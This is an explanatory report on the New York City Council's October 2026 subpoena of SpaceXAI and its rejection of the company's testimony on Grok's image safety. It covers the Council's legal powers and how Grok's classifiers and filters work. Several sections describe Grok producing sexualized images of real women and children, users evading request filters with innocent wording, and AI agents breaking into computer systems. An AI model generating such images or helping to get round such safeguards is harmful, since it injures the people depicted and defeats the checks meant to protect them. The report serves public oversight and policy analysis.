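# The New York City Council's subpoena of SpaceXAI and its rejection of the company's testimony on Grok (October 2026)

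## The Council, SpaceXAI and Grok

On 16 October 2026 SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, testified before the New York City Council's Committee on Technology about the safety of its chatbot, Grok. The company had missed a hearing on 5 October despite a subpoena from the Council (a binding legal order to testify or produce documents, which a legislature generally needs a court to enforce). It agreed to appear after the Council said it would ask a judge to intervene. Its witness was Gabriela Castillo Madrid, its senior manager of global government affairs. Council Speaker Julie Menin told her that Grok had produced a sexualized image of Menin within seconds, and called the company's testimony "simply unacceptable", according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*.

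Besides Castillo Madrid, the Council heard from Devin Kim, a former employee who alleges that SpaceXAI fired him after he raised safety concerns about Grok. It also heard from Jess Asato, a British Member of Parliament in a legal dispute with the company over explicit images and videos that she says Grok made of her.

### The Council and its Speaker

The New York City Council is the city's legislature. Its members represent districts, pass local laws and can override the mayor's vetoes. On 29 January 2026, they overrode former mayor Eric Adams's vetoes of bills on worker protection and housing. A bill before the Council is labelled "Introduction", or "Intro.", and given a number.

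Members also hold oversight hearings on city agencies and other organizations. For example, the Council has called the presidents of ten colleges and universities to testify under oath on 8 December 2026 about how they protect students from sexual misconduct.

Council members elect a Speaker from among themselves to lead the Council. Julie Menin, a Democrat who represents District 5 in Manhattan, won the vote on 7 January 2026 for a term that runs to 2029. She first won election to the Council in 2021. She had earlier held several posts in city government, running the departments responsible for consumer protection and for the media industry and directing New York's work on the 2020 census, according to The New York Editorial Board's *Julie Menin on Leading the City Council* (2026).

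Julie Menin became Speaker promising stronger oversight. By August, City & State's *Where are the subpoenas Julie Menin touted?* (2026) noted that she had issued no subpoenas in eight months, and described the power as one the Council rarely used. She issued her first on 28 September, to SpaceXAI, as Tissera reported in *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk's SpaceXAI* (2026). Its target was a private company headquartered in Texas rather than a city department.

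Most of the Council's detailed work happens in committees, small groups of members who examine bills and question witnesses on one subject. Carmen De La Rosa, who represents Marble Hill, chairs the Committee on Technology. The committee's agenda for 25 November 2025, reproduced in tldrgov's *Committee on Technology* (2025), already included a bill to create an office of algorithmic accountability and another, Intro. 926, to set basic standards for city agencies' use of AI.

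Menin presented her own bill, Intro. 926, to the committee in October 2024, before she was Speaker. According to citymeetings.nyc's *Council Member Julie Menin discusses AI governance and introduces Intro 926* (2024), she cited a state comptroller's report that had found gaps in how key agencies governed their AI, and the Department of Education's use of an AI tool it had not reported. The bill concerned the city's own conduct, which the Council already supervises. Questioning the companies that build AI systems is different because they do not answer to the Council in the way an agency does.

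### From xAI to SpaceXAI

Musk founded the business as xAI in March 2023 and released Grok that November. In March 2025 he combined xAI with X Corp., the owner of the social network X (formerly Twitter), under a single holding company. SpaceX, his rocket company, bought the combined firm on 2 February 2026. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Gerut (2026) called the purchase unconventional in *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*.

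Musk's stated aim in the acquisition was to put data centers in space, according to *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI* (Tamsut, 2026). Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reported that xAI had billions of dollars of debt, little revenue, and was under pressure from regulators because its chatbot had spread sexualized images. The problem with the images was therefore public knowledge when SpaceX took over the company, eight months before the Council's hearings.

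In May 2026 Musk announced that xAI would stop existing as a separate company and that Grok and X would form SpaceX's AI division. SpaceX went public on 12 June, in the largest initial public offering to date, at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion. In July the AI business took the name SpaceXAI.

The name SpaceXAI lasted about three months. On 4 October, the day before the Council's first hearing, a user on X asked Musk about changing it to SpaceXSI, and he answered, "Yes, we will make that change." Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) linked the change to President Donald Trump's push to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The company renamed its X account on 10 October and had put the new brand on its website by 13 October. By the time Castillo Madrid appeared before the committee, her employer was calling itself SpaceXSI, but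 Menin and the local press still used SpaceXAI.

Later court cases use different names again. Oregon's November lawsuit over Grok's images named four defendants: X Corp., SpaceX and two companies called SpaceX Super Intelligence, one a corporation and the other an LLC (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). The LLC is the former SpaceXAI. SpaceX appears under its formal name, Space Exploration Technologies Corp.

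### Grok and the social network X

Grok answers written questions in ordinary language and creates and edits images on request. People can use it through its own website and app or directly on X, and its availability on X explains much of the trouble. According to the Oregon complaint, a user could reply to another person's post, tag the @grok account, and ask it to alter the picture in that post. Grok would then post the result as a public reply.

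This could happen even if the person in the photograph had never used Grok or agreed to anything. Because the same company ran both the image tool and the network, whoever asked for the image already had somewhere to publish it. With most other image generators, people have to use a separate service to spread the picture.

Oregon's lawyers, citing SpaceX's own filings, said X and Grok together had about 550 million monthly active users in the year to 31 March 2026. Roughly 117 million of them, or about one in five, used Grok's AI features. People who never use Grok can still see its images on X or appear in them.

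### Why a city legislature took an interest

The Council's letter to SpaceXAI described an inquiry into risks to public safety, cybersecurity, economic stability, privacy, consumers and businesses, and into whether those risks "warrant immediate legislative action to protect New Yorkers". Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026) quotes the letter from CNBC's reporting. The Council did not originally set out to investigate sexualized images. Its inquiry followed a series of incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, broke into computer systems without permission. Chen's *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (2026), published on the morning of the first hearing, noted that several federal agencies were among the victims.

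The 5 October hearing was a rare sitting of the full Council on a single subject. It was meant to examine the risks of AI and review several bills, according to CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony* (2026). Four of SpaceXAI's competitors, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to appear under oath, according to Stan's *'These firms owe it to the public'* (2026). Anthropic chose Logan Graham, the head of its Frontier Red Team, while the other three chose policy staff.

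Menin's office also lined up former AI company employees as witnesses. Chen named Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic, Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. Menin invited other current and former staff to come forward, on the record or in confidence. None of the three Chen named had worked at SpaceXAI, so Kim's appearance on 16 October filled that gap and added a critic.

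The follow-up hearing was narrower, and its topic came from SpaceXAI's record. Since December 2025, X users had been using Grok to alter photographs of women and children so that they appeared in bikinis or transparent clothing. Regulators in several countries responded, and people in the pictures sued. Council members could therefore ask SpaceXAI about a known safety failure in a product that New Yorkers could open on their phones.

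Council members also had a personal stake, since they are public figures whose photographs anyone can find. Deputy Speaker Nantasha Williams is sponsoring Intro. 504, a bill to prohibit unauthorized AI-generated depictions of elected officials. She argued that fabricated pictures of officials saying or doing things they never did threaten public trust. Menin's demonstration with her own likeness fit that argument closely.

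The Council's inquiry into SpaceXAI still covered more than images, though they were its most vivid part. The Riverdale Press' *'Unable to produce answers to basic questions'* (2026) quotes De La Rosa complaining afterwards about unanswered questions on privacy, guardrails, whistleblower protection and the risk of AI systems going rogue. Her complaint was about AI companies in general.

### Sexualized images, nudification and safeguards

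A sexualized image presents a person in a sexual way, with or without nudity. Nudification is a narrower term for using AI to make a clothed person appear undressed. If someone uploads a photograph of a council member at a podium and asks for a version in which she lies on a bed in a suggestive pose, still wearing her suit, the result is a sexualized image. It is not nudification because it shows no more skin than the original, so a law or filter aimed at nudity would not cover it. An image altered to put a woman in a bikini is plainly sexualized, but whether it is also nudification depends on who defines "undressed".

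The difference affects how to read the company's assurances. On 14 January 2026 X's Safety account announced measures to stop the @Grok account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. In November, responding to the Oregon lawsuit, a company spokesperson said it had designed Grok's protections to refuse every request for "explicit images of minors or real people". The hypothetical picture of the woman in her suit shows no revealing clothing and is arguably not explicit, so Grok could produce it without contradicting either assurance as worded. A report of a "sexualized" image therefore does not by itself prove that a particular safeguard failed; one would need to know what the image showed and what the rule prohibited.

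A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a system from producing forbidden output, whether or not it works. Some safeguards block a request before Grok makes an image, while others check the finished image and withhold it if it is forbidden. The company says it does both with classifiers, which are programs that sort material into categories such as allowed and forbidden. It says they screen every request and check every resulting image. Oregon alleges that Grok lacked adequate filters of either kind.

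### Chronology

- 28 September 2026: Menin and the Council's general counsel, Nwamaka Ejebe, issue a subpoena to Musk and SpaceXAI. It requires Musk or another representative to testify.
- 5 October: The full Council holds its AI safety hearing. Four other AI companies send witnesses and SpaceXAI does not. Menin says the Council will take the matter to court.
- 13 October: The Council announces that the company has agreed to testify.
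- 16 October: Castillo Madrid testifies before the Committee on Technology, and Menin rejects the testimony as unacceptable.
- 23 October: The Riverdale Press publishes De La Rosa's account of what the committee will do next, namely send follow-up letters and pursue more legislation. This is the latest known step on the Council's side.
- 23 November: The attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia announce separate lawsuits over Grok's images.
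- 1 December: News comes of a suit by New Mexico against Musk himself, along with xAI, X and SpaceX, over sexual images of real children in the state, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). Like the Oregon and Virginia cases, it is a state's action and not the Council's.

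## How the subpoena brought SpaceXAI to testify

Between 15 and 17 September 2026, Menin wrote to the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, asking them to take part in the hearing on 5 October. She gave them until 25 September to answer. Meta agreed and promised to send a senior leader. Google and Anthropic declined, OpenAI had not committed by the deadline, and SpaceXAI did not reply, as Stan reported.

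Menin then authorized subpoenas for the four companies that had not agreed, with service to start at 9 a.m. on Monday 28 September. OpenAI and Google agreed on Sunday, and Anthropic confirmed late that night, a few hours before its subpoena was due to be served. In a press release on Monday, the Council said that every company except Meta had confirmed only after an explicit threat of subpoena, according to The Riverdale Press' *Major AI firms will testify in front of city council, Menin says* (2026). The dates support this fairly well, since Google and Anthropic had both refused by Friday and agreed by the end of Sunday, though the Council had an obvious interest in making the threat look effective.

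SpaceXAI had still not responded on Monday, so Menin and Ejebe, the Council's general counsel, issued the subpoena to the company and Musk. The company could send someone other than Musk to testify, although Vazquez (2026) wrote in the Spanish headline of *Elon Musk al estrado* ("Elon Musk to the stand") that Musk had to answer for the risks of his AI.

### The Council's power to investigate

The Council's authority comes from the New York City Charter, the city's equivalent of a state constitution. Under section 29, the Council can investigate the property, affairs and government of the city, and matters that bear on the Council's other powers. It can investigate through its standing committees or as a committee of the whole, in which all 51 members sit together. It chose the committee of the whole for 5 October. Committees can require people to attend, question them under oath and demand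 papers relevant to the inquiry.

Because a Texas-based AI company is not part of the city's property, affairs or government, the Council has to rely on its other powers to question one, above all the power to pass local laws. American courts have long treated gathering information as part of making laws. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the US Supreme Court held that Congress could compel testimony from a private citizen, an Ohio banker, because it might use what it learned to legislate.

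This is probably why Menin and Ejebe tied the inquiry to possible legislation in their letter, and why the Council put AI bills on the agenda for the same hearing. A general wish to hold Musk to account would have been a much weaker basis for a subpoena.

According to City & State's *Why can't the City Council get the NYPD to show up* (2023), the Speaker or the chair of a standing committee can sign a subpoena after a majority vote of the committee. The article dealt with subpoenas to city officials, who were then the usual targets.

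### Menin's first subpoena, and the Council's first to a private actor

Tissera had called the subpoena the first from Menin, who had been Speaker for less than nine months. On 16 October the New York City Council made a broader claim about its own history, calling the subpoena the "Council's First Subpoena to Private Actor" in the title of its press release.

The Council had issued subpoenas before. In 2004 it sent six to current and former officials of Mayor Michael Bloomberg's administration, according to The New York Sun's *City Council Issues Six Subpoenas to Mayoral Officials in Velella Probe*. Members wanted to know why a city commission had let Guy Velella, a former state senator, out of jail after only three months. In 2005 the Council subpoenaed an education official about an anti-bullying law, and in 2021 it issued a subpoena about the police department's contract for a robot dog.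 Its subpoenas more often demanded documents than testimony. When City & State asked several experts on the Council in 2023, none could recall it compelling anyone to testify since 2005.

The Velella case slightly complicates the Council's claim, because some of the people the Council subpoenaed had already left the administration and were in one sense private citizens. But the Council was asking about the use of public office. Its claim is still true if "private actor" means a person or company outside government whose own business is under investigation.

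In January, Kelner (2026) reported in *New York City Council Poised to Reinvigorate Investigative Authorities and Issue Subpoenas*, written for the law firm Covington, that Menin intended to subpoena private parties "for the first time", though Kelner may have been relying on what Menin's side had said. Menin's stated targets then were "bad actor corporations". In March, a council member told City & State (2026) that the Council should revive the power and use it against "predatory corporations" as well as to get information from city agencies. The plan to subpoena companies was therefore older than the AI inquiry.

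In August, Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration declined to appear at an oversight hearing on its new tax on second homes, City & State reported. Menin could have subpoenaed the administration but did not. About six weeks later, she issued a subpoena to SpaceXAI.

### The missed hearing and the threat of court

On 5 October the other four companies testified, but SpaceXAI sent nobody. The Council had warned a week earlier that it might seek enforcement in the New York State Supreme Court, the state's main trial court. Menin then said the Council would do so.

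If a witness ignores a subpoena to appear in court, the court can punish the witness for contempt. A city council has to take a longer route, under section 2308(b) of New York's Civil Practice Law and Rules (CPLR), the state's code of civil procedure:

1. The Council asks the Supreme Court to compel the witness to comply.
2. The judge decides whether the Council had the authority to issue the subpoena. If it did, the judge must order compliance, and can add costs of up to $50.
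3. The witness also owes the Council a penalty of up to $50, plus any damages that the failure to comply caused.
4. If necessary, the judge can issue a warrant for a sheriff to bring the witness in.

Under this provision, missing the hearing exposed SpaceXAI to a penalty of about $100 plus any damages the Council could prove, a trivial amount for a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Disobeying the judge's order would be a more serious risk, because that is contempt of court, and the fines for contempt can grow by the day. In April 2022 a New York judge began fining Donald Trump $10,000 a day for failing to obey an order to hand over documents that the state attorney general had subpoenaed in a civil investigation. Trump paid $110,000.

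Section 2308(b) also covers witnesses who appear but refuse, without reasonable cause, to answer a proper question. A judge can jail them until they answer, but a witness who honestly does not know the answer has not refused. After the 16 October hearing, De La Rosa complained that the company had been "unable to produce answers to basic questions", according to The Riverdale Press. If the reason was ignorance, the Council would have had little basis for asking a judge to act, and its better course would be to demand documents or call someone who knows more.

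### What SpaceXAI could have argued

SpaceXAI could challenge the subpoena without waiting for the Council to go to court. Under CPLR 2304, it could ask the Council to withdraw or change the subpoena and, if the Council refused, ask the Supreme Court to quash (cancel) it.

Such motions are hard to win. In *Anheuser-Busch v. Abrams* (1988), a dispute over subpoenas from the state attorney general, New York's highest court held that a judge should quash an investigator's subpoena only if it is obvious that the subpoena will uncover nothing legitimate, or if the information is "utterly irrelevant to any proper inquiry". The investigator must still show authority to investigate and some basis for doing so, but does not need to prove that anyone broke the law.

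SpaceXAI would have had a weak case that the subpoena was irrelevant to the Council's work, since New Yorkers could use Grok, the Council was considering bills on AI safety, and Grok's safety record had already drawn regulators' attention in several countries. The company would have had a better case that the Council lacked authority. It could have argued that the inquiry was really about national problems outside a city's powers, such as AI agents breaking into federal computer systems, and that state or federal law leaves a city no room to regulate AI developers. The Council could reply that it was still finding out what laws were needed, and that a court could review any law once it passed. That reply seems stronger, but if SpaceXAI was the first private target, no judge had yet applied section 29 to a company in its position.

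The company could also have objected that one week between the subpoena and the hearing was too little time to prepare sworn testimony on a technical subject. However, Menin had sent the invitation in mid-September, and a sympathetic judge would more likely have moved the date than cancelled the subpoena. Concerns about trade secrets also seldom excuse a witness altogether, because a judge can attach conditions to testimony, such as letting the witness give some of it in private.

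### Could the Council reach a company in Texas?

Distance was probably SpaceXAI's best argument, at least against any demand that Musk appear in person. Under the state's Judiciary Law, New York courts can ordinarily subpoena only people "found in the state", and a New York sheriff cannot bring in a witness from Texas. A city council's subpoena power is unlikely to reach further than a court's.

A corporation's location is harder to determine than a person's, but the rules on lawsuits offer some guidance. The US Supreme Court held in *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014) that a company has to answer claims of every kind only where it is "at home", which usually means the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its main office. Courts in other states can generally hear only cases connected with what the company does there. SpaceX is not at home in New York on that test, but it offers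 Grok to people in the city, so the Council's questions about Grok were fairly directly connected with its business there.

It is less clear how far this reasoning applies to a subpoena. Judges developed it for defendants, but the Council was calling SpaceXAI as a witness and had not accused it of breaking a city law. The Council would also have had to prove that it had properly delivered the subpoena to someone entitled to accept it for the company. This is easier if a company is registered to do business in New York, because registered companies must designate the secretary of state to accept legal papers. However, registration alone does not settle whether a court has power over the company.

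As a city body, the Council can legislate only on certain subjects. Once it has a proper subject, it enforces its subpoena through a state court, whose orders apply across New York State. None of this would therefore be different if the Council were a state body.

### The choice of witness

Menin and Ejebe accepted Musk or another representative, which avoided a fight over whether they could bring in Musk himself but left the choice of witness to the company. On the morning of 16 October, Norman-Diamond and Cirrone (2026) named the witness as Castillo Madrid in *New York City Council to question SpaceX official over AI safety*. She worked in government affairs, while some of the Council's questions were about how Grok's safeguards work and how the company treats employees who criticize them. Every company at the first hearing except Anthropic had also sent policy staff.

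The Council could have tried to insist on an engineer or on Musk. In New York civil cases, a party that wants to question a company before trial can name a particular officer or employee, but the company can usually send someone else if it gives notice in time. A Council hearing is not a civil case, though a judge might well apply a similar rule. To be sure of getting a particular person, the Council would have to subpoena that person individually and serve the papers in New York. For a chief executive, it should also expect to explain why nobody more junior would do.

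A more practical option is to list the subjects and let the company choose the witness. In federal court, Rule 30(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires an organization to choose a witness who can testify about a list of topics, and to prepare that witness with what the organization knows. The rule does not apply to witnesses before a city council, but nothing obvious prevents the Council from including a similar list in its next subpoena.

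### The agreement to testify

SpaceXAI agreed to testify before a judge had to decide any of these questions. On 13 October, eight days after the missed hearing, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Finally Agrees To Testify* (2026) reported that the company would appear. It testified three days later, as CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* (2026) confirmed.

Both sides had reasons to settle. In 2023, after police officials refused to attend a Council hearing on the unit that polices protests, a former Council employee told City & State that the other side in such a standoff can resist and play "a game of chicken", daring the Council to sue. If the Council sued and lost, it might hesitate to issue subpoenas in future. The employee gave that risk little weight, saying, "You can't really lose a power you're not using." The 2005 dispute also ended without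 a court battle, when the subpoenaed education official eventually testified after the Bloomberg administration initially pushed back.

The stakes were higher with SpaceXAI. A ruling that section 29 does not cover private companies, or companies based elsewhere, would have helped every business that Menin might want to question. If the Council had won, SpaceXAI would have been under a court order to comply, and other companies would have found it harder to refuse. SpaceXAI's four competitors had already testified, so it was defending a position that no other company in the industry had held to.

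Menin credited the subpoena and the threat of "continued legal action" with bringing SpaceXAI to testify, in remarks that BKReader published. The sequence of events supports her, since the company ignored an invitation and then a subpoena, and testified only when it faced the prospect of a court case. SpaceXAI may also have disliked being the only company that stayed away. BKReader wrote that a subpoena "compelled" the company to testify, which fairly describes the pressure, but legal compulsion would have required a judge's order, and there is no sign of one.

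There is no sign of any other ruling on the subpoena either. The New York City Council's *Press Releases* from late October into November mention a lawsuit with the mayor over payments to school staff, but no case against SpaceXAI. This is weak evidence, because the Council could have filed papers after 5 October and dropped them a week later without announcing it. But a full ruling in those eight days would have been very quick, and the Council had little reason to seek one once the company had agreed to appear.

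The delay changed the hearing SpaceXAI faced. On 5 October, its witness would have appeared before all 51 council members alongside representatives of four other companies. When Castillo Madrid testified eleven days later, no competitors were there to share the questions, and a former SpaceXAI employee testified against the company.

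## How Grok makes and edits images, and where safeguards act

Grok users can describe a scene to get a new image, or upload a photograph and ask Grok to change it. Editing is more dangerous for people who have never used Grok, because it can start from a real person's face.

### From a written request to a picture

In December 2024, xAI replaced the outside model behind Grok's images with its own, Aurora. xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024) describes Aurora as an "autoregressive mixture-of-experts network" trained on billions of examples of mixed text and images from the internet.

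An autoregressive model builds its output piece by piece, basing each piece on the ones before it. Chatbots write this way, repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. For pictures, developers typically use a separate program to divide each picture into small patches and give each patch a code. The model trains on text and picture codes together, getting better at predicting the next code. In the process, it learns in detail which visual patterns go with words like "beard" or "sunset".

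When someone asks for a picture, the model starts from the words of the request and predicts one code after another until it has enough for a whole image. Another program then turns the codes into pixels. The model usually picks each code partly at random, so the same request can give a different picture every time, and a single attempt is a poor guide to what Grok usually does. ("Mixture-of-experts" only means that part of the network works on each piece, which saves computing power.)

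### What changes when there is a photograph

To edit an image, the model produces a picture that fits both the uploaded photograph and the user's written request. Engineers say the photograph "conditions" the result. If the request mentions only the background, a good editing model will keep the face, hair and clothes close to the original.

A model can draw anyone from a photograph, but from words alone it can draw a recognizable person only if its training data included many labelled pictures of them, which mostly means celebrities and politicians. xAI worked on the ability to draw people from photographs. Grok Imagine, which replaced Aurora in July 2025, kept people's faces closer to the source picture, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), a report on an investigation under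 Canada's privacy law for businesses.

The company's newest image model came out on 7 August 2026. According to xAI's announcement, *Image 2.0* (2026), users can point at one region of a picture and change only that, or combine up to five input images. The announcement does not describe the model's technical design, training data or safeguards. Neither it nor the Aurora announcement discloses whether the company removed sexual pictures from the training data, or how often its filters fail.

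### Who can make a request

In an everyday use, a lawyer might upload a headshot and type "change the background". Image 2.0 has ready-made templates for both headshots and background changes.

The lawyer needs an account, and probably a subscription, to use the standalone Grok app. By June 2026 xAI had told the Canadian commissioner that it no longer let free users generate images in the app's Imagine tab and limited what they could make in the Chat tab. In August tbreak's *Grok Imagine 2.0* said the free tier still allowed "the occasional test generation".

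Account limits slow mass production and let the company ban repeat offenders. They do not stop a subscriber with bad intentions who has not been caught, and they shut out harmless users who will not pay.

Age limits are a weaker safeguard. The company's terms bar children under 13 from registering, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks such documents. But in January Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that rates media for families, concluded that teenagers could easily get "the full adult experience". Asking for identity documents would stop more teenagers, but it would also require collecting documents from everyone else. An age limit on accounts applies only to the user, so it does not protect a child whose photograph is being edited.

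### Checks on the words and the photograph

The companies told the commissioner that their classifiers filter requests by looking for certain key words, such as "child". Other classifiers score a whole passage. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers, describes one that scores text and images so that developers can block a request or send it to a human reviewer. Grok's classifiers may work differently, but a request to "change the background" should pass either kind.

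Checking the wording of a request catches blunt requests before the company uses any computing power on them. It will also sometimes block a parent who wants to brighten a child's birthday picture. A more serious weakness is that people can describe a forbidden result in innocent language. X Corp. and xAI said that "adversarial users" did this in late December 2025. xAI later told the commissioner that it had improved its detection of requests to remove or alter clothing, and was testing a system that considers a request's context.

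To check the photograph itself, the company uses lists of hashes, including those of the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and a system can use it to recognize a known illegal image without a person looking at it. False alarms are rare, but the method works only for images that investigators have already found and listed, which will not include a schoolgirl's holiday photograph or the lawyer's headshot.

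Classifiers can also estimate whether the person in a photograph is a minor. xAI said it had improved its age estimation too. Such a check will wrongly block some photographs of young-looking adults and allow some of teenagers who look older.

A rule about "real people" is also hard to apply, because a photograph and a lifelike generated portrait can look the same. The company can treat every lifelike face as real, and so refuse some edits of invented characters, or it can guess and sometimes mistake a real person for an invented one.

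### Why a photograph cannot show consent

A lawyer's headshot doesn't show whether the lawyer or a former partner uploaded it. This hardly matters if the request is for a new background. But if the request is to put the person in a bikini, the same photograph and wording could be used by the lawyer for a swimwear shoot or by the former partner for abuse.

The company could ask users for a live selfie and compare it with the upload. That would work for people editing pictures of themselves, but not for a photographer with a model's written permission. The company would also have to collect data on users' faces. It could accept signed permission forms instead, but these are easy to fake.

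X Corp. and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that they had no process for checking consent and that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. The commissioner disagreed, because the companies built and host the tool, but accepted that checking consent might be impractical on a general-purpose service. In that case, the commissioner said, the safeguards had to prevent sexualized images of real people altogether. In practice, this means refusing such edits no matter who asks. That would also block a few legitimate users, which seems acceptable.

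X has since given users a limited way to stop Grok from editing their photos. Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos* describes an unannounced setting in the upload menu of X's iPhone app. The setting covers photos that users upload themselves, so it helps little when someone else posts the photo.

### Training the model, and checking its output

Developers can also build safeguards into the model itself. They commonly train language models to refuse certain requests, and use human ratings to make forbidden output less likely, according to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024). With image models, they can leave sexual pictures out of the training data so that the model is bad at producing them, but this can also make it worse at harmless images such as medical drawings or classical nudes.

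The measures xAI listed for the commissioner included filters, moderation and hash lists, but not this kind of training. The company had a commercial reason to avoid it, because it was selling sexual content as a feature. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, told Business Insider that a company that draws no hard line has "a more complex problem with more gray areas". If a model can draw a nude invented adult and can also copy a face from a photograph, filters have to stop it from combining the two.

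The check on the finished picture therefore provides much of the protection. It does not depend on how the user phrased the request, and it can catch cases where the model changed the lawyer's clothes when asked only for a new background. Such a classifier can recognize nudity fairly easily, but a suggestive pose in ordinary clothes is harder. It is also harder to judge whether Grok added the bikini or the person was already wearing one, which requires comparing the result with the original.

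Every classifier needs a cut-off score, and moving it reduces one kind of error but increases another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users make a million edits and 1,000 of them are forbidden. A filter that catches 95% of the forbidden images and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will let 50 forbidden images through. It will also block 9,990 harmless ones, which will make up about nine in ten of all blocked images. A company with paying customers will feel pressure to loosen the filter.

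Something like this may have happened in spring 2026. On 30 April, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Grok users were getting "Content Moderated" notices on harmless edits as well as explicit ones, and that subscribers were complaining. A day later, users said that explicit edits were working again in the Imagine tab. Users' accounts alone do not show whether xAI changed the filter on purpose.

### Reporting and removal

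Users can report forbidden images that get past the safeguards, either from a menu in Grok or by email. The company says it passes suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. It can also suspend the account responsible. In the winter of 2025–26, X and xAI also searched for forbidden images without waiting for reports.

Reporting works best where other people can see the picture. Images that the @grok account posts in a public thread are public by default, while those made in the standalone app stay private unless the user shares a link. The person in a private image may never learn that it exists. xAI told the commissioner that it had no reliable way to break down the harmful images made in the standalone app. Removing an image also doesn't recover copies that others have already saved. A hasty moderator can take down a legitimate picture,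 though the lawyer's new headshot should never reach a moderator.

### Grok's image features from 2024 to December 2025

Most of the dates below come from the companies' statements to the Canadian commissioner. Grok began making images in August 2024, only on X and with another firm's model. xAI released Aurora that December. xAI's usage policy, in force from 2 January 2025, prohibited sexualizing children and "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", but did not mention undressing anyone (xAI, 2025).

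In March 2025 xAI let people request images by tagging @grok in a public thread on X, and about a month later it added editing. About eight months after that, editing by public reply caused an international scandal. xAI had not made a separate privacy assessment for the @grok account, reasoning that it was just another way to reach existing services. This overlooked the fact that @grok posts its replies publicly.

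Grok Imagine followed in July, according to the companies, and press coverage of the public launch appeared on 5 August. Cyber Daily's *Grok's new AI image generator can make NSFW content* (2025) described a release to paying subscribers on Apple devices, with a "spicy" mode for sexually explicit videos of up to 15 seconds. PetaPixel's *xAI's Grok AI Lets Users Create 'Spicy' NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) warned that the tool "not only lacks many guardrails but actively celebrates their omission".

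On 23 and 24 December 2025 xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. The button sent users to Grok's website, where they could edit the picture and post it back to X, but the commissioner found that most of the problem images came through @grok. The button may have mattered mainly because it showed millions of people that they could edit a stranger's photograph. The companies said they learned of the sexualized images on 28 December and began to respond that day.

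### The restrictions of January 2026

xAI took more than ten days to introduce new technical limits. It told the commissioner that on 8 January it stopped @grok from making sexualized images of identifiable people and limited image generation through the account to paying subscribers. Nolan (2026) reported the paywall the next day.

On 14 January, X's Safety account set out two rules. The block on revealing edits of real people applied to "all users, including paid subscribers", as quoted by TechSpot. X would also block people from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only "where it's illegal", according to Matthews (2026). Under that wording, whether a New Yorker could generate such images depended on how the company read New York law.

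The announcement did not mention the standalone site. xAI later told the commissioner that it had extended its block to that site on the same day, 14 January. But Paul Bouchaud of the nonprofit AI Forensics told Wired at the time that he could still upload a photograph to Grok Imagine and have the person put in a bikini. Either the block came later than xAI said or it did not work well at first.

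xAI kept adding features while it tightened the rules. It opened Grok Imagine to outside developers in late January and released a new video version on 2 February, TechSpot reported. By June, researchers who spoke to Wired thought the new filters had reduced undressing edits of real people, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Wired still found fully explicit videos of women who appeared to be invented.

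### Rules and versions in October 2026

The policy in force when Castillo Madrid told the committee about strict controls took effect on 14 August. It prohibits "undressing or nudifying real persons" and altering a real person's likeness "to depict them in an intimate or sexual context" (SpaceXSI, 2026). ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Nudifying Real Persons* (2026) shows that the undressing clause was already in the policy by 12 July. The policy page's heading uses a name that Musk announced only in October, so the company evidently edited the page without changing its date.

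The policy's wording covers more than X's January statement, because a suggestive pose in ordinary clothes could well count as an intimate or sexual context. This matters for Menin's demonstration, since an edited picture could break the policy without showing more skin than the original.

Still, the policy sets rules for users, who can be suspended for breaking them, and does not promise that Grok will refuse prohibited requests. It does not ban all sexual images, and the company's privacy policy warns that some modes may produce "sexual situations", according to ConductAtlas. Under the usage policy, users also may not bypass the safeguards without the company's written consent, so an outside researcher who does so to test them risks losing the account.

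By then, Image 2.0 was the "Quality Mode" on Grok's website and apps. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026) recorded that it appeared in the company's developer documentation on 13 August, alongside a video model numbered 1.5. Runware's *Grok Imagine Image Quality*, a reseller's page, gave 2 November as the shutdown date for the previous image model, so on the day of the hearing people could still use either model, depending on the service.

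## What SpaceXAI said under oath, and why the Speaker rejected it

SpaceXAI's four competitors testified eleven days before it did, so the Council could compare SpaceXAI's witness with theirs. Their hearing, on 5 October, was the first since 2022 at which the whole Council sat as a committee, according to Hell Gate's *Grilling the New Masters of the Universe* (2026). It lasted ten hours and eight minutes. BetaNYC, a civic technology group whose executive director also testified, runs the archive *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, which counts 106 speakers and 830 turns. The average turn took about 44 seconds, including prepared statements. At that pace, members could press a witness for a yes or no but had little chance to hear a full technical explanation.

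### The promise Menin asked for

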